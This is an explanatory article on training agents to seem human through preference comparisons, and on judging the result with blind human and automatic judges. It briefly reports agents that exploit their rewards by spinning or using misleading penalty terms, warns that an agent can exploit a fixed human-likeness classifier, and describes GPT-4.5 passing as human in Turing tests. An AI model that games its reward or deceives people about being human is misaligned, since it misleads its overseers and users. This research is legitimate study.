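# Training agents to behave like humans from preference feedback, and testing the result with human judges

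## What human-likeness means and how comparisons can teach it

An *agent* is a trained system that acts or speaks, such as a game character, a robot hand or a language model. Most developers train an agent to do a task well. Some also want it to do the task the way a person would, but nobody can write a formula for human-likeness. Developers can instead show a judge two behaviours, ask which looks more human, and train the agent toward the judge's choices. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which replaces a hand-written objective with people's reactions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups that independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011.

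### Why a successful agent can look wrong

In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that scored well in Banana Collector, a 3D game in which the player gathers bananas. The agent constantly shook and spun, which human players found unsettling. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) studied game characters that reliably reached their destination but swung the camera wildly and kept running into walls. AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes peaked at 900 to 1,500 actions per minute, while human players reach at most 600.

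The cause lies in how reinforcement learning works. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a using its *policy*, π(a|s), which is usually a neural network and gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then changes and returns a number, the *reward*. A *trajectory* is the record of one stretch of behaviour, (s0, a0, s1, a1, …). Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards along its trajectories, usually with later rewards counting a little less. Two trajectories with the same sum count equally in training, however different they look.

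The reward for the navigation agents illustrates this. It had four terms: −0.01 for every step, −1 for dying, a small credit for getting closer to the goal, and +1 for reaching it. Two trajectories that both reach the goal in 60 steps, about what a skilled agent needs, each lose 0.60 for time, gain 1 for arriving and collect the same credit for getting closer. If the camera moves smoothly in one and whips round at every step in the other, the totals are still equal (ignoring the discount on later rewards), so training doesn't push the policy toward either. Spinning lowers the total only if it wastes time. In Banana Collector, some shaking even helps the agent collect bananas, so it raises the task reward.

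Developers can penalize each bad habit they notice, but a list of faults does not define human-like behavior. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people easily spot clearly unnatural behavior such as aimless spinning, while human-like behavior has no clear boundary.

### Three meanings of human-likeness

The word covers at least three properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

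*Statistical similarity* means that the agent's behaviour matches recordings of people. Researchers measure how far the agent's trajectories lie from a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded trajectories of people doing the task. For a language model, they can measure how probable the model makes the answers that people wrote. The match has to include people's mistakes and disagreements. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning. Their answers agreed with the official label only 69.7% of the time on average, so a system with a perfect score on those tests would not answer as people do.

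*Perceived human-likeness* is how often people who do not know the source judge a behaviour to be human, or more human than another. It depends on the audience as much as on the agent. Some of the technology workers interviewed for *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) used "humanlike" to mean the back-and-forth of a conversation, while others meant the sophistication of the task.

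*Shared process* means that the agent produces its behaviour through the same kind of internal workings as a person. Ying and colleagues cite the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like outputs without genuine cognitive processing. Nor do more human-like internal workings guarantee more human-like behaviour. Spiking neural networks imitate biological neurons more closely than ordinary networks do, yet according to *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), they often predict behaviour and brain activity less well.

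All three diverge in one experiment. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, trained a simulated robot hand to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. An agent trained with RLPD, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, opened the door in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without a grip. One judge complained that it was "glitching its hand through the door handle". As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose MAQ, which restricts the agent to short sequences of movements distilled from demonstrations. They combined MAQ with RLPD and with another algorithm, IQL, and showed videos to 19 judges. In the similarity scores below, 0 means that an agent acts at random, and 1 means that it is as close to the human recordings as they are to one another.

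| Agent | Similarity of state sequences | Similarity of action distribution | Task success | Chosen over a real human recording | Win rate in ranking trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.48 | 14% | 13% | 38% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.24 | 68% | 24% | 38% |
| MAQ+IQL | 0.63 | 0.74 | 39% | 32% | 61% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 0.56 | 0.70 | 52% | 39% | 71% |

MAQ raises both similarity to the human recordings and the judges' ratings of human-likeness, so the two properties clearly overlap, but they are not the same. MAQ+IQL is closest to the recordings, yet the judges found MAQ+RLPD more human-like in both trials. That difference is small and there were only 19 judges, so it is weak evidence on its own. The two agents without MAQ provide better evidence. RLPD is much farther from the recordings than IQL but passed for human nearly twice as often, although the two tied in the ranking trial. A likely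 reason is that people in the recordings open the door, so a hand that fumbles and fails looks less human even if its movements are statistically closer to theirs. Guo and colleagues did not test that explanation.

An agent can look humanlike without sharing the process behind human behavior. In the ranking trial, MAQ+RLPD scored 71%, against 74% for the human recordings. Yet it acts by picking an entry from a learned codebook, which a neural network decodes into a sequence of joint movements, and this is not a plausible account of how people open doors.

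Judges who compare behaviours without knowing the source measure perceived human-likeness, whether their answers serve as training feedback or as a final test. Their answers are not evidence about the process that produced the behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) similarly finds that human-likeness ratings in general are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour. Judges' answers are evidence about statistical similarity only where the judges can notice a difference. Someone who sees a single answer from a chatbot cannot tell that the chatbot gives nearly the same answer every time, where a hundred people would give a wide range.

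Whether it is enough for an agent to seem human depends on its purpose. A game studio needs characters that seem human so that players stay immersed. Milani and colleagues therefore asked their judges which video looked more like the way people navigate in reality. They avoided asking who was at the controls, because they wanted convincing characters and did not want to deceive players. Simulated patients, on whom medical trainees practise conversations, also mainly need to seem human. Roboticists hope that human-like movement will make a machine safer to work beside and easier to trust, which again depends on how people perceive it. But results from simulated users and survey respondents are reliable only to the extent that the distribution of simulated answers matches the real one, and judges cannot establish that match by finding each answer plausible.

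### More human-like is a different question from better

Most language models have already gone through preference training, but the judges in that training chose the better response rather than the more humanlike one. People may want an assistant to be patient and thorough while their own answers to the same question are brief, informal or incomplete. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting discrepancy the Turing-test gap.

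Their argument starts from the standard training objective, which raises the reward while keeping the policy near its starting point. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each response y by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the reward, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Suppose people give two answers equally often, the model matches them before training, and raters score one answer a point higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives the favoured answer 73% of the time, so it no longer matches people. Only a reward that scores all human answers alike would preserve the match.

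Yuan and colleagues then tested this on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and StackExchange. They trained two language models on the same answers, either weighting them all equally or giving popular ones more weight. Popularity weighting led the models to assign lower probability to unseen human answers in all four combinations of model and site. Weighting toward the unpopular answers had the same effect, as did randomly shuffling the weights in all forty runs. The harm therefore comes from weighting some human answers more than others, regardless of which ones are favoured.

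Even judges asked to pick the "more human-like" answer favour some answers over others. If a model already matched the full range of human behaviour, training on their choices would pull it toward whatever strikes them as typically human. In practice agents start a long way from that range, so the pull can help. Yuan and colleagues show that training reaches human behaviour exactly when the reward encodes the mismatch between people and the starting model. Asking which answer is more human-like is at least an attempt to measure that mismatch. Ordinary preferences do not appear to capture it. In three widely used datasets, Yuan and colleagues found no consistent sign that raters favoured responses statistically closer to human writing, once they compared responses of similar length.

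Asking which agent is more pleasant is also different from asking which is more human-like. Participants who wrote with an artificial partner in *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) generally regarded it as a tool that did not need to seem human, and one called its attempts to mimic a human corrector "a little bit unsettling". The two qualities can even conflict: one of the technology workers remarked that certain comma errors made a chatbot seem more human, though few people would consider such errors an improvement.

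### From comparisons to a score

A *preference comparison* is a judgement that one of two behaviours has more of the wanted property. Agents can also learn from demonstrations, but Kaufmann and colleagues list three drawbacks: somebody has to be able to perform the task well, the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine. The first two apply here, but the third matters little because a demonstration is human behaviour by definition. Comparisons avoid the first drawback, since a person who could never steer a simulated body joint by joint can still say which of two jumps looks more real.

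*ICPL* (2024) describes training a simulated humanoid to jump. The natural measure of a jump is height off the ground, but the humanoid achieved height by lifting its legs, and selecting for height would have preserved that behaviour. Instead, a volunteer repeatedly chose the movements that looked promising, even though some were poor jumps at first. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off. In a later vote, 17 of 20 participants preferred the result.

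To train on such choices, developers usually turn them into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each behaviour a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the higher scorer about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The formula can also convert a win rate into a score difference. MAQ+RLPD beat real human recordings in 39% of comparisons, which puts it about 0.45 below them. An agent that nobody could tell from a person would have a difference of zero.

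For behaviour over time, r is usually the sum of the rewards at each step. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the 2017 version, in which the probability of preferring a segment of behaviour depends exponentially on its total reward. A judge's single verdict on a clip is therefore evidence about the reward at every step.

The model is simple because it makes strong assumptions. It gives every behaviour one score on one scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which judges usually choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. When 27% of the choices go to the lower-scored behaviour, the formula does not show whether every judge wavers or a quarter of them have a different idea of what human means. The score also reflects whichever question the judges answered, since the arithmetic is the same for "better" and "more human-like".

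The process has three parts. First, people or an automatic judge compare pairs of behaviours to provide a *signal*. *Training* then uses their choices. Developers often fit a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour, so that it makes the observed choices as probable as possible, and then reinforce the policy for high-scoring behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the preferred and rejected examples. Finally, in a *blind test*, new judges compare the trained agent with people or other agents. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) carried out all three steps with language models in *HAL*. They derived an automatic score from transcripts in which people had chatted with a human and a machine, used it to rank conversations with invented patients, and trained on 7,175 of the resulting pairs with DPO. Sixty-nine people then played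 doctor to two simulated patients side by side and said which seemed more human. One model had a win rate of 61.8% after training, against 53.6% before. The researchers had fitted the score to records of who was human, while participants judged who seemed human, so the gain suggests that the two criteria overlapped, at least in these conversations.

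## Asking people which behaviour looks more human

A *perception label* records which of two clips a person judged to show more human-like behaviour. That judgement depends on how the person understands the question and what they can notice in the clips, so both limit what an agent can learn from the labels.

### Wording the question

Milani and colleagues asked the judges of their game characters, "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?" The judges also explained each choice in writing, and their explanations showed that they had interpreted the question in different ways. Two coders reviewed 53 of the explanations. Eleven were clearly about how people play video games, only two were clearly about how people move in reality, and the other 40 could have been about either. One judge ruled out a character because it had jumped down a drop that would have badly hurt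 a real person. Another took a brief bump into a wall as a sign of a human player, because players get distracted and look away.

If developers train on such answers, a long drop counts against a character in some labels but not in others. Milani and colleagues suspect that they primed the judges by asking about the judges' video game experience. They recommend describing the situation that judges should imagine, or asking about the other reading too, to make the contrast obvious. The word "human" also doesn't specify what kind of human. Here the instructions told judges to assume a competent player who knows the map, so getting lost should not have made a character seem more human.

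*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) introduced MotionPercept, a large dataset of judgements on computer-generated animations of the human body. Annotators had to pick the animation that was "most natural, visually pleasing, and free of artifacts". These qualities often go together, but a stumble can look natural without being visually pleasing. The instructions also named typical faults, such as jitter, sliding feet and distorted limbs, and told annotators to reject animations that had them. This probably makes answers more consistent, but it also means the labels partly reflect the researchers' idea of what looks wrong.

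Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *AlignDiff*, instead asked crowd workers to compare each pair of videos of a simulated two-legged walker separately on speed, torso height, stride length, preference for one leg and "humanness". Separate answers let developers check what influences judgements of humanness. If the faster walker almost always won on humanness too, judges might be treating speed as a sign of humanness, which a single overall question would not reveal.

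### What judges see and which answers they can give

The set-ups also differ in the material that judges compare and the answers open to them.

| Study | Material | Choice | When nothing stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | Two game videos | The more human-like | Judge must still choose |
| Dong and colleagues | Two videos of a simulated robot | The stronger on each attribute | Judge can call them comparable |
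| *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* | Four short animations | The best | "All good" or "all bad" |
| *ICPL* | Six videos of trained agents | The best and the worst | Judge must still choose |
| Hasan and colleagues | Live chats with two chatbots | Five-point scale from "certainly A" to "certainly B" | "Tie" |

A MotionPercept animation lasts 2.5 seconds (60 frames at 24 frames a second). That is long enough to notice a sliding foot, but a judge of navigation needs longer to see whether a character is heading somewhere. Milani and colleagues discarded recordings shorter than ten seconds because pilot studies suggested that judges could not assess them. Even so, judges felt less certain about an agent whose clips averaged 8.3 seconds than about one whose clips averaged 15.3 seconds. They picked out the human equally often for both agents, with a median accuracy of 83%,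 so the shorter clips may have reduced their confidence but not their accuracy. Conversations take longer to judge. Participants in the study by Hasan and colleagues exchanged at least two turns with each chatbot and took a median of 3 minutes 24 seconds per decision.

Longer clips yield fewer labels per hour. They also make it harder to tell which moment decided the judge's choice, and a reward model that sums per-step scores has to infer that moment. Dong and colleagues argue that no single step can show an attribute such as humanness, so their model gives each whole trajectory one score per attribute.

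A video can also leave out information a judge needs. *ICPL* dropped a task in which a robot dog followed random commands, because viewers could not tell whether it was following them. In a running task, a volunteer mistook the second-fastest of six humanoids for the fastest, because the two fastest ran in slightly different directions.

Researchers usually try to hold everything constant except how the human or agent behaves. The four animations in a MotionPercept question shared a prompt and length and differed only in the random noise that started the generator. Milani and colleagues matched the destinations in their human and agent videos. Without this matching, a judge may prefer an easier route or a more graceful activity, and the label would teach the agent little about how people move.

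Asking annotators to choose from more than two clips gives more comparisons per question. Four clips form six pairs, and picking the best settles three of them, since the winner beats each of the others. Picking the best and worst of six clips settles nine of the fifteen pairs, because the winner beats the other five and the loser also loses to the four in the middle. But these comparisons are not independent. If an annotator clicks on the wrong clip in a set of four, up to three pairs are wrong.

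Judges who see no difference have to guess if the form demands a choice, and training then treats the guess as a real preference. Dong and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the training loss for a tied pair is

−½ log P − ½ log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted probability that the first video wins. The loss is smallest at P = ½, so a tie pulls the two scores together. The MotionPercept researchers left out every question that an annotator had answered with "all good" or "all bad". There were only 418 of these, or 2.29%, so the omission probably cost little. Still, "all bad" is a judgement that a comparison cannot express, because even the best of four poor animations wins its comparisons.

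Judges' stated certainty may not be a good way to weight their answers, because in the navigation study it was a poor guide to accuracy. Median uncertainty on a five-point scale was 2.17 for an agent that judges usually told apart from a human. It was also 2.17 for a later agent, trained with extra penalties for unnatural movement, which they could tell apart from a human no better than chance.

### Agreement among annotators and what their labels can teach

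MotionPercept contains answers to 18,260 questions about 73,040 animations. All ten annotators answered the same 312 questions so that the researchers could compare their answers. They were unanimous on 82.37% of these, and any two of them agreed on about 90%.

Part of that agreement comes from the annotation procedure. Annotators studied a guide with example videos and had to pass a pilot test. An expert checked a tenth of every batch, and annotators had to redo the whole batch if 90% or less of the checked answers matched the expert's. High agreement after such training shows that people can apply shared criteria consistently, but it is weaker evidence that untrained viewers would arrive at the same criteria.

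Later tests suggest that the labels reflect something other viewers also see. The researchers used 52,563 pairs to train and test MotionCritic, a network that gives each animation a single score. It agreed with the annotators on 85% of unseen pairs, compared with 72% for the best existing measure, a rule about contact between the body and the ground. On animations from a different generator, MotionCritic agreed with a new judge 81% of the time.

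The researchers also used MotionCritic to score 1,190 recordings of real human movement and sorted them into five groups by score. Ratings from five new viewers agreed well with the scores, and the lowest group contained recording faults. MotionCritic can therefore give a low score to a movement that a person really made. This is useful for finding damaged recordings, but it also confirms that the score measures how natural a movement looks, regardless of who or what produced it.

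When the researchers used MotionCritic to fine-tune an animation generator, new viewers increasingly preferred the results as training went on. After 600 steps, 98% of the animations still matched the requested action, the same as at the start, but by step 800 only 88% did. The annotators were not asked whether the animations matched the requested action, so that has to be measured separately.

Dong and colleagues instead used their labels to train a model to rate each attribute from 0 to 1, then trained a second model to produce movement with any requested rating. To test the second model, they asked for an attribute at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, shuffled the three videos and had people sort them. Across all attributes, they collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. For humanness, sorting accuracy was 93% for the walker and 73% for a more complex humanoid, compared with 64% and 28% for the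 best competing methods.

People could evidently tell which video was supposed to be more human, but ranking three machine-made videos cannot show that the top one would pass for a person. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the most human-like walker in a collection gets a high rating even if they all look mechanical. Developers have to include recordings of real people among the clips to find out how far the best walker falls short of looking human.

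### Steering a humanoid toward a human jump

The humanoid-jump experiment in *ICPL* needed far fewer answers, because a language model did much of the work between them. The instruction was to make a simulated humanoid "jump like a real human". Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, received the instruction and a description of the simulated body. It wrote six reward functions, which are short programs that calculate a reward from quantities such as speed and joint position.
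2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained one agent on each function, and the system made a video of each trained agent.
3. A volunteer watched the six videos and picked the best and the worst.
4. The two corresponding functions went back to GPT-4o with a record of how each of their terms had behaved in training. GPT-4o also received the reward histories of earlier winners and a description of how successive winners differed. It then wrote six new functions.

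The volunteer never had to read the reward functions' code, where labels can be misleading. One function from the running task has terms called penalties for force, unnatural poses and large actions. The code converts each quantity x into exp(−x), which shrinks as x grows, and then subtracts the result, so using more force raises the reward very slightly. The volunteer had chosen that function because its humanoid seemed to run fastest.

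The most common jump was what *ICPL* calls a leg-lift jump. The humanoid first raised one leg, which lifted its centre of mass, and then pushed off with the other. It then lowered the raised leg to stay in the air longer. A selector that chose only by height would probably have kept picking such jumps, and *ICPL* found that these jumps improved little in later rounds.

In the first round, the volunteer passed over the leg-lift jump and chose a humanoid that seemed to attempt a jump with both legs but never left the ground. The reward function behind that attempt got both legs working together, and GPT-4o built on it in later rounds. Choosing a behaviour for its potential works when the judge is guiding a search round by round, but a reward model trained on the same choice would learn to score a failed jump above a successful one.

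Twenty new volunteers later compared the human-guided jump with one from runs in which GPT-4o had received no feedback. Each saw the two videos side by side, in random order, and 17 of the 20 preferred the human-guided jump. Guessing would be unlikely to produce such a clear result, but the volunteers stated a general preference and may have considered height or balance as well as human-likeness. The vote also compared only one finished jump from each method, so it does not show how often a new run would produce a jump as good.

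*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents the jump as one case of a general method in which a language model produces batches of answers and a judge picks the best and worst in each batch. It gives the same account of the leg-lift jump as *ICPL* and reports the same vote, and its scores for human-guided agents on five other robot tasks match *ICPL*'s exactly. This appears to be the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication.

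The two papers differ on who picked the rival video, which affects how to interpret the vote. According to *ICPL*, a volunteer picked it from five runs without feedback, each with 36 candidates. Both videos would then have benefited from human selection, and the difference between them would come from feeding the choices back. According to Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o picked it from 30 candidates. In that case, the human-guided jump might have won simply because a person had chosen it.

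A standard run of five rounds takes 49 comparisons by *ICPL*'s count. Each round takes five comparisons to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest, for a total of 45. Choosing among the five winners takes four more. Conventional preference learning achieves much less with so few comparisons. In one test, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run while a program made the choices. ICPL scored 12.04 after 49 comparisons, while the best conventional method scored 5.99 after 49 and 8.54 after 15,000.

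GPT-4o has already learned roughly what running or jumping involves, while a conventional reward model has to learn everything from the labels. However, the judge can choose only from what the language model generates. If none of the first six humanoids had used both legs, the volunteer could not have chosen that movement. Each round also took hours of training, so an experiment lasted two to three days.

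### What judges say they go by

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 written explanations by the reason given. Judges most often mentioned how smoothly a character moved, whether it seemed to have a goal, and how it responded to its surroundings. Some mentioned collisions or compared the character with their own way of playing, and others could give only a feeling as their reason.

Judges who were good at spotting the human tended to describe human movement as smooth, while less accurate judges more often took smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move too perfectly. That expectation was wrong for these agents, though it could become right as agents improve. Judges gave much the same reasons whether the agent was easy or impossible to tell from a human. People seem to have a fairly fixed idea of how humans move, which helps them only while agents move differently.

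For chatbots, 55 participants in the study by Hasan and colleagues described their criteria, and many named more than one:

| Criterion | Participants out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Naturalness of the conversation | 24 |
| Brevity | 22 |
| Recognisable AI markers, such as the long dash | 18 |
| Excessive politeness or formality | 17 |
| Intuition | 14 |
| Casual language | 12 |
| Imperfections, filler words and punctuation | 11 |

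"Naturalness" mostly restates the question. Brevity and the absence of long dashes are more concrete, but they are easy to produce without changing anything else about a conversation. A developer could ban the dash with a single instruction, which would remove a clue that 18 of these participants used. Brevity also depends on the situation, since a short answer that suits a simulated patient would seem odd from someone telling a long story.

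Such explanations may not describe what drove a judgement, because people give them after choosing. Hasan and colleagues found that the reasons judges gave in an older set of Turing tests were very often wrong, and had a language model write new ones for their automatic score. Reported reasons still help developers find out what a set of labels contains. If most judges mention brevity, the developers should check whether the preferred answers are simply the shorter ones.

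Judges asked only "Which is more human-like?" will rely on their own stereotype of a human, so it helps to name the person and the setting, for example a patient answering a doctor by text message. Developers who want to measure perceived human-likeness should keep lists of cues out of the instructions, since judges will otherwise look for the items on the list. They can ask about speed, length or politeness in separate questions and collect written reasons for a sample of the choices. If the aim is only to remove known faults from an animation, a list works better.

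### When simulated labellers can replace people

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often test training methods with a *simulated labeller*, a program that calculates the true task reward of two clips and always prefers the one with the higher reward. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) checked this practice against labels from a crowd of people, using tasks that involved making a simulated body stand, walk and run.

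They concluded that the program is a good substitute for human labellers in some circumstances. Agents trained on its labels could perform about as well as those trained on human labels, even when the program did not agree closely with people. Human labels produced better agents early in training, but the program's labels produced better ones by the end. Training only on clips that people largely agreed about did not meaningfully improve the agents, so the usual practice of discarding disputed labels may help less than expected.

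*ICPL* made a similar comparison by repeating five robot tasks with volunteers in place of the program. On the ant task, agents scored 9.35 without feedback, 11.14 with human choices and 12.04 with the program's choices. On a task where a robot hand had to turn an object, the scores were 9.48, 10.74 and 13.23. Human choices therefore helped, but less than those of a program with access to the exact score. Part of the gap may be due to the language models, because the human experiments used GPT-4o and the simulated ones used an older version of GPT-4.

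In AlignDiff, viewers sorted videos with 85% accuracy when the training labels came from people and 74% when they came from scripts. Most of the gain came from the walker, where accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, while the humanoid hardly changed. The researchers' automatic measure gave the opposite result, with scripted labels working better. But that measure uses the rating model trained on the labels, so it can give high scores for consistency with the labels even where viewers see little difference, which makes the human sorting test better evidence of what viewers notice.

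A language model could also act as the judge. Yu and colleagues tried this on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the judge picked the best candidate solution in each round. The final solutions were correct 60% of the time with a language model as judge and 70% with a human expert. They did not repeat the jump experiment with a language model choosing the best and worst videos in every round, so their results don't show whether it would have passed over the leg-lift jump.

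A more basic problem with using a scripted labeller for human-likeness is that the script would need a reward formula, which the labels are supposed to replace. The script in these experiments works because somebody has already written down the true reward for running or turning an object. Dong and colleagues note that humanness can be judged only by human intuition.

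## Automatic judges of human-likeness

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can give. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained game characters for 20 million steps. At the game's rate of about 210 decisions in 50 seconds, that is roughly 1,300 hours of play, which would take one person more than five months of eight-hour days to watch. The judgements would also go out of date, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

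Developers therefore use an *automatic judge*, which is any classifier, scoring rule or language model that rates human-likeness in place of a person. People may still supply its training examples, but the judge scores the agent's new behaviour without human help. What it measures depends mainly on its training labels.

### Identity labels and perception labels

An *identity label* records whether a human or a machine really produced a behaviour. Identity labels take almost no work to collect, because developers know where each recording came from, whereas somebody has to spend time on each perception label.

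| Pair shown to a person | Identity label favours | Perception label favours |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a clumsy agent; the person picks the human | The human | The human |
| A human and a convincing agent; the person picks the agent | The human | The agent |
| Two agents | Neither | The one the person picks |

The middle row is common in conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a chat experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. An automatic judge trained on the identity labels from those games would learn to mark down conversations that most people found human.

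### Six classifiers for a navigation game

Devlin's team wanted to predict which game characters people would find human-like, but assumed that developers could obtain human judgements only for the final test. They therefore trained their classifiers on labels showing whether a person or an agent controlled the character. Seven people and two agents ran to targets in a large 3D game. The *symbolic* agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the target. The *hybrid* agent also received a coarse image of how far away its surroundings were. The researchers used 100 recordings from four of the people for training and 40 from the other three for testing, along with recordings of the agents.

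They compared six classifiers, which differed in their input and in how they handled time:

| Classifier | Input | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|
| SYM-FF | Position in the game | Each moment separately |
| SYM-GRU | Position in the game | As a sequence |
| VIS-FF | Video frames | Each frame separately |
| VIS-GRU | Video frames | As a sequence |
| TD-CNN | The route drawn from above | One image of the whole route |
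| BC-CNN | A "bar code" that squeezes each frame into one line and stacks the lines | One image of the whole video |

Each classifier calculates p, the probability that a person produced the recording. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where the identity label y is 1 for a person and 0 for an agent. For a human recording, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

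Both position-based classifiers correctly identified the source of 85% of the test recordings, compared with 58% for the one that used the route drawing. Devlin and colleagues had not expected positions to work best, because the human judges watched video. They think the video classifiers probably learned details peculiar to the small training set (overfitting). The position-based classifiers may also have used signs that viewers would hardly notice. For example, the agents could turn only by fixed angles such as 30, 45 or 90 degrees, while the people steered with a mouse.

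The researchers then compared the classifiers with 60 human judges. Whenever a pair included a real person, the majority of judges picked that person, so the identity and perception labels matched for these pairs. The 85% is therefore also the rate of agreement with the majority of judges, but these pairs cannot show whether a classifier had learned what people notice or only what distinguishes a machine from a person.

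When comparing two agents, people usually found the hybrid agent more human-like than the symbolic one, but all six classifiers had low accuracy on these pairs, and some ranked the agents in nearly the opposite order to people. Each of two surveys had only four such pairs, so the exact accuracies mean little. Still, there is no evidence here that any of the six designs can do the task.

Training mostly compares an agent's attempts with one another, so it needs a judge that can rank them. If a classifier gives one attempt a 1% chance of being human and another a 2% chance, the training algorithm will reinforce the second. But the classifier was trained to score every agent recording at zero, so nothing in its training made that ranking match human opinion. A classifier could even reach perfect accuracy by detecting only the agents' fixed turning angles, and it would then give an agent no credit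 for moving more smoothly or no longer bumping into walls.

Devlin and colleagues did not use their classifiers as a reward and recommend against doing so, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

### How HAL turns conversations into a score

HAL, the method by which Hasan and colleagues trained simulated patients, also relies on identity labels. Its score, however, is a weighted sum of traits that a developer can read. They built it in six steps:

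1. They took 1,116 games from the experiment by Jones and Bergen. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and a machine and then decided which was the human. Removing games in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words left 557.
2. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, read both conversations from each game, picked the one it took for human and wrote three to five short statements about what had distinguished them. This produced 2,735 statements.
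3. A clustering program grouped statements with similar meanings into 53 clusters. A language model then merged the clusters into 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."
4. GPT-5 rated each conversation separately on all 32 traits, from 1 (mostly absent) to 5 (clearly present).
5. A logistic regression learned a weight for each trait, so that the weighted sum of the ratings predicted who was really human.
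6. The researchers kept the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fitted the weights again.

The statements in step 2 are less reliable than they look because GPT-5 picked the right conversation in only 64.8% of the 557 games. When it picked the wrong one, the traits it described as human were the machine's. The 2,735 statements must include some from most of these nearly 200 games, since five statements per game would give at most 2,785 in total.

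The final score is

score = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + w16·a16 + b

where each a is a rating, each w is a weight, and b is a constant, −2.662. The table calculates the sum for an invented patient who writes short, untidy messages and does not joke.

| Trait | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.374 | 5 | 6.87 |
| Typos and uneven punctuation | 0.708 | 3 | 2.12 |
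| Lowercase texting style | 0.470 | 4 | 1.88 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.343 | 3 | 1.03 |
| Building on the other person's message | 0.312 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Impatience or a quick ending | 0.256 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.122 | 3 | 0.37 |
| Staying on topic and steering the chat | −0.182 | 3 | −0.55 |
| Direct answers with personal details | −0.190 | 4 | −0.76 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.219 | 2 | −0.44 |
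| Emojis and playful spelling | −0.247 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Playful humour | −0.312 | 1 | −0.31 |
| References to recent activity | −0.356 | 2 | −0.71 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.427 | 2 | −0.85 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.501 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.727 | 4 | −2.91 |

The products add up to 6.44, and subtracting 2.66 leaves a score of 3.78. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), converts this into a 98% probability that the patient is human. If the patient gave the same answers at greater length and the brevity rating fell from 5 to 2, the score would drop to −0.34 and the probability to 42%, so a change in brevity alone can reverse the result.

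### Why some human traits lower the score

Nine of the sixteen weights are negative, although GPT-5 proposed every trait as a sign of a human. A conversation with the top rating on all sixteen traits would score −0.54, which the formula converts to a 37% chance of being human.

Hasan and colleagues explain that the weights reflect whatever separated humans from machines in these particular games. The machines' instructions probably affected the weights. In about half of the games that Jones and Bergen analysed, the machine had instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, so slang and niche references could easily be signs of a machine. The statements from games that GPT-5 misjudged could have had a similar effect, since they list things the machines did well.

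A trait can also get a negative weight even if it is more common among humans overall, because each weight measures what the trait adds when the other ratings stay the same. For example, people who write brief messages with typos may also use slang. Brevity and typos already raise their score, so the weight on slang depends on whether humans or machines use more of it in conversations that match on brevity and typos.

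Whatever the cause, an agent scores higher if it drops idiomatic phrasing, humour and follow-up questions. Hasan and colleagues point out that participants in their later test mentioned criteria similar to HAL's traits. They match the participants' remarks about casualness to brief replies, emojis, idiomatic phrasing and humour, but three of those four traits lower the score.

### Beating people at identification

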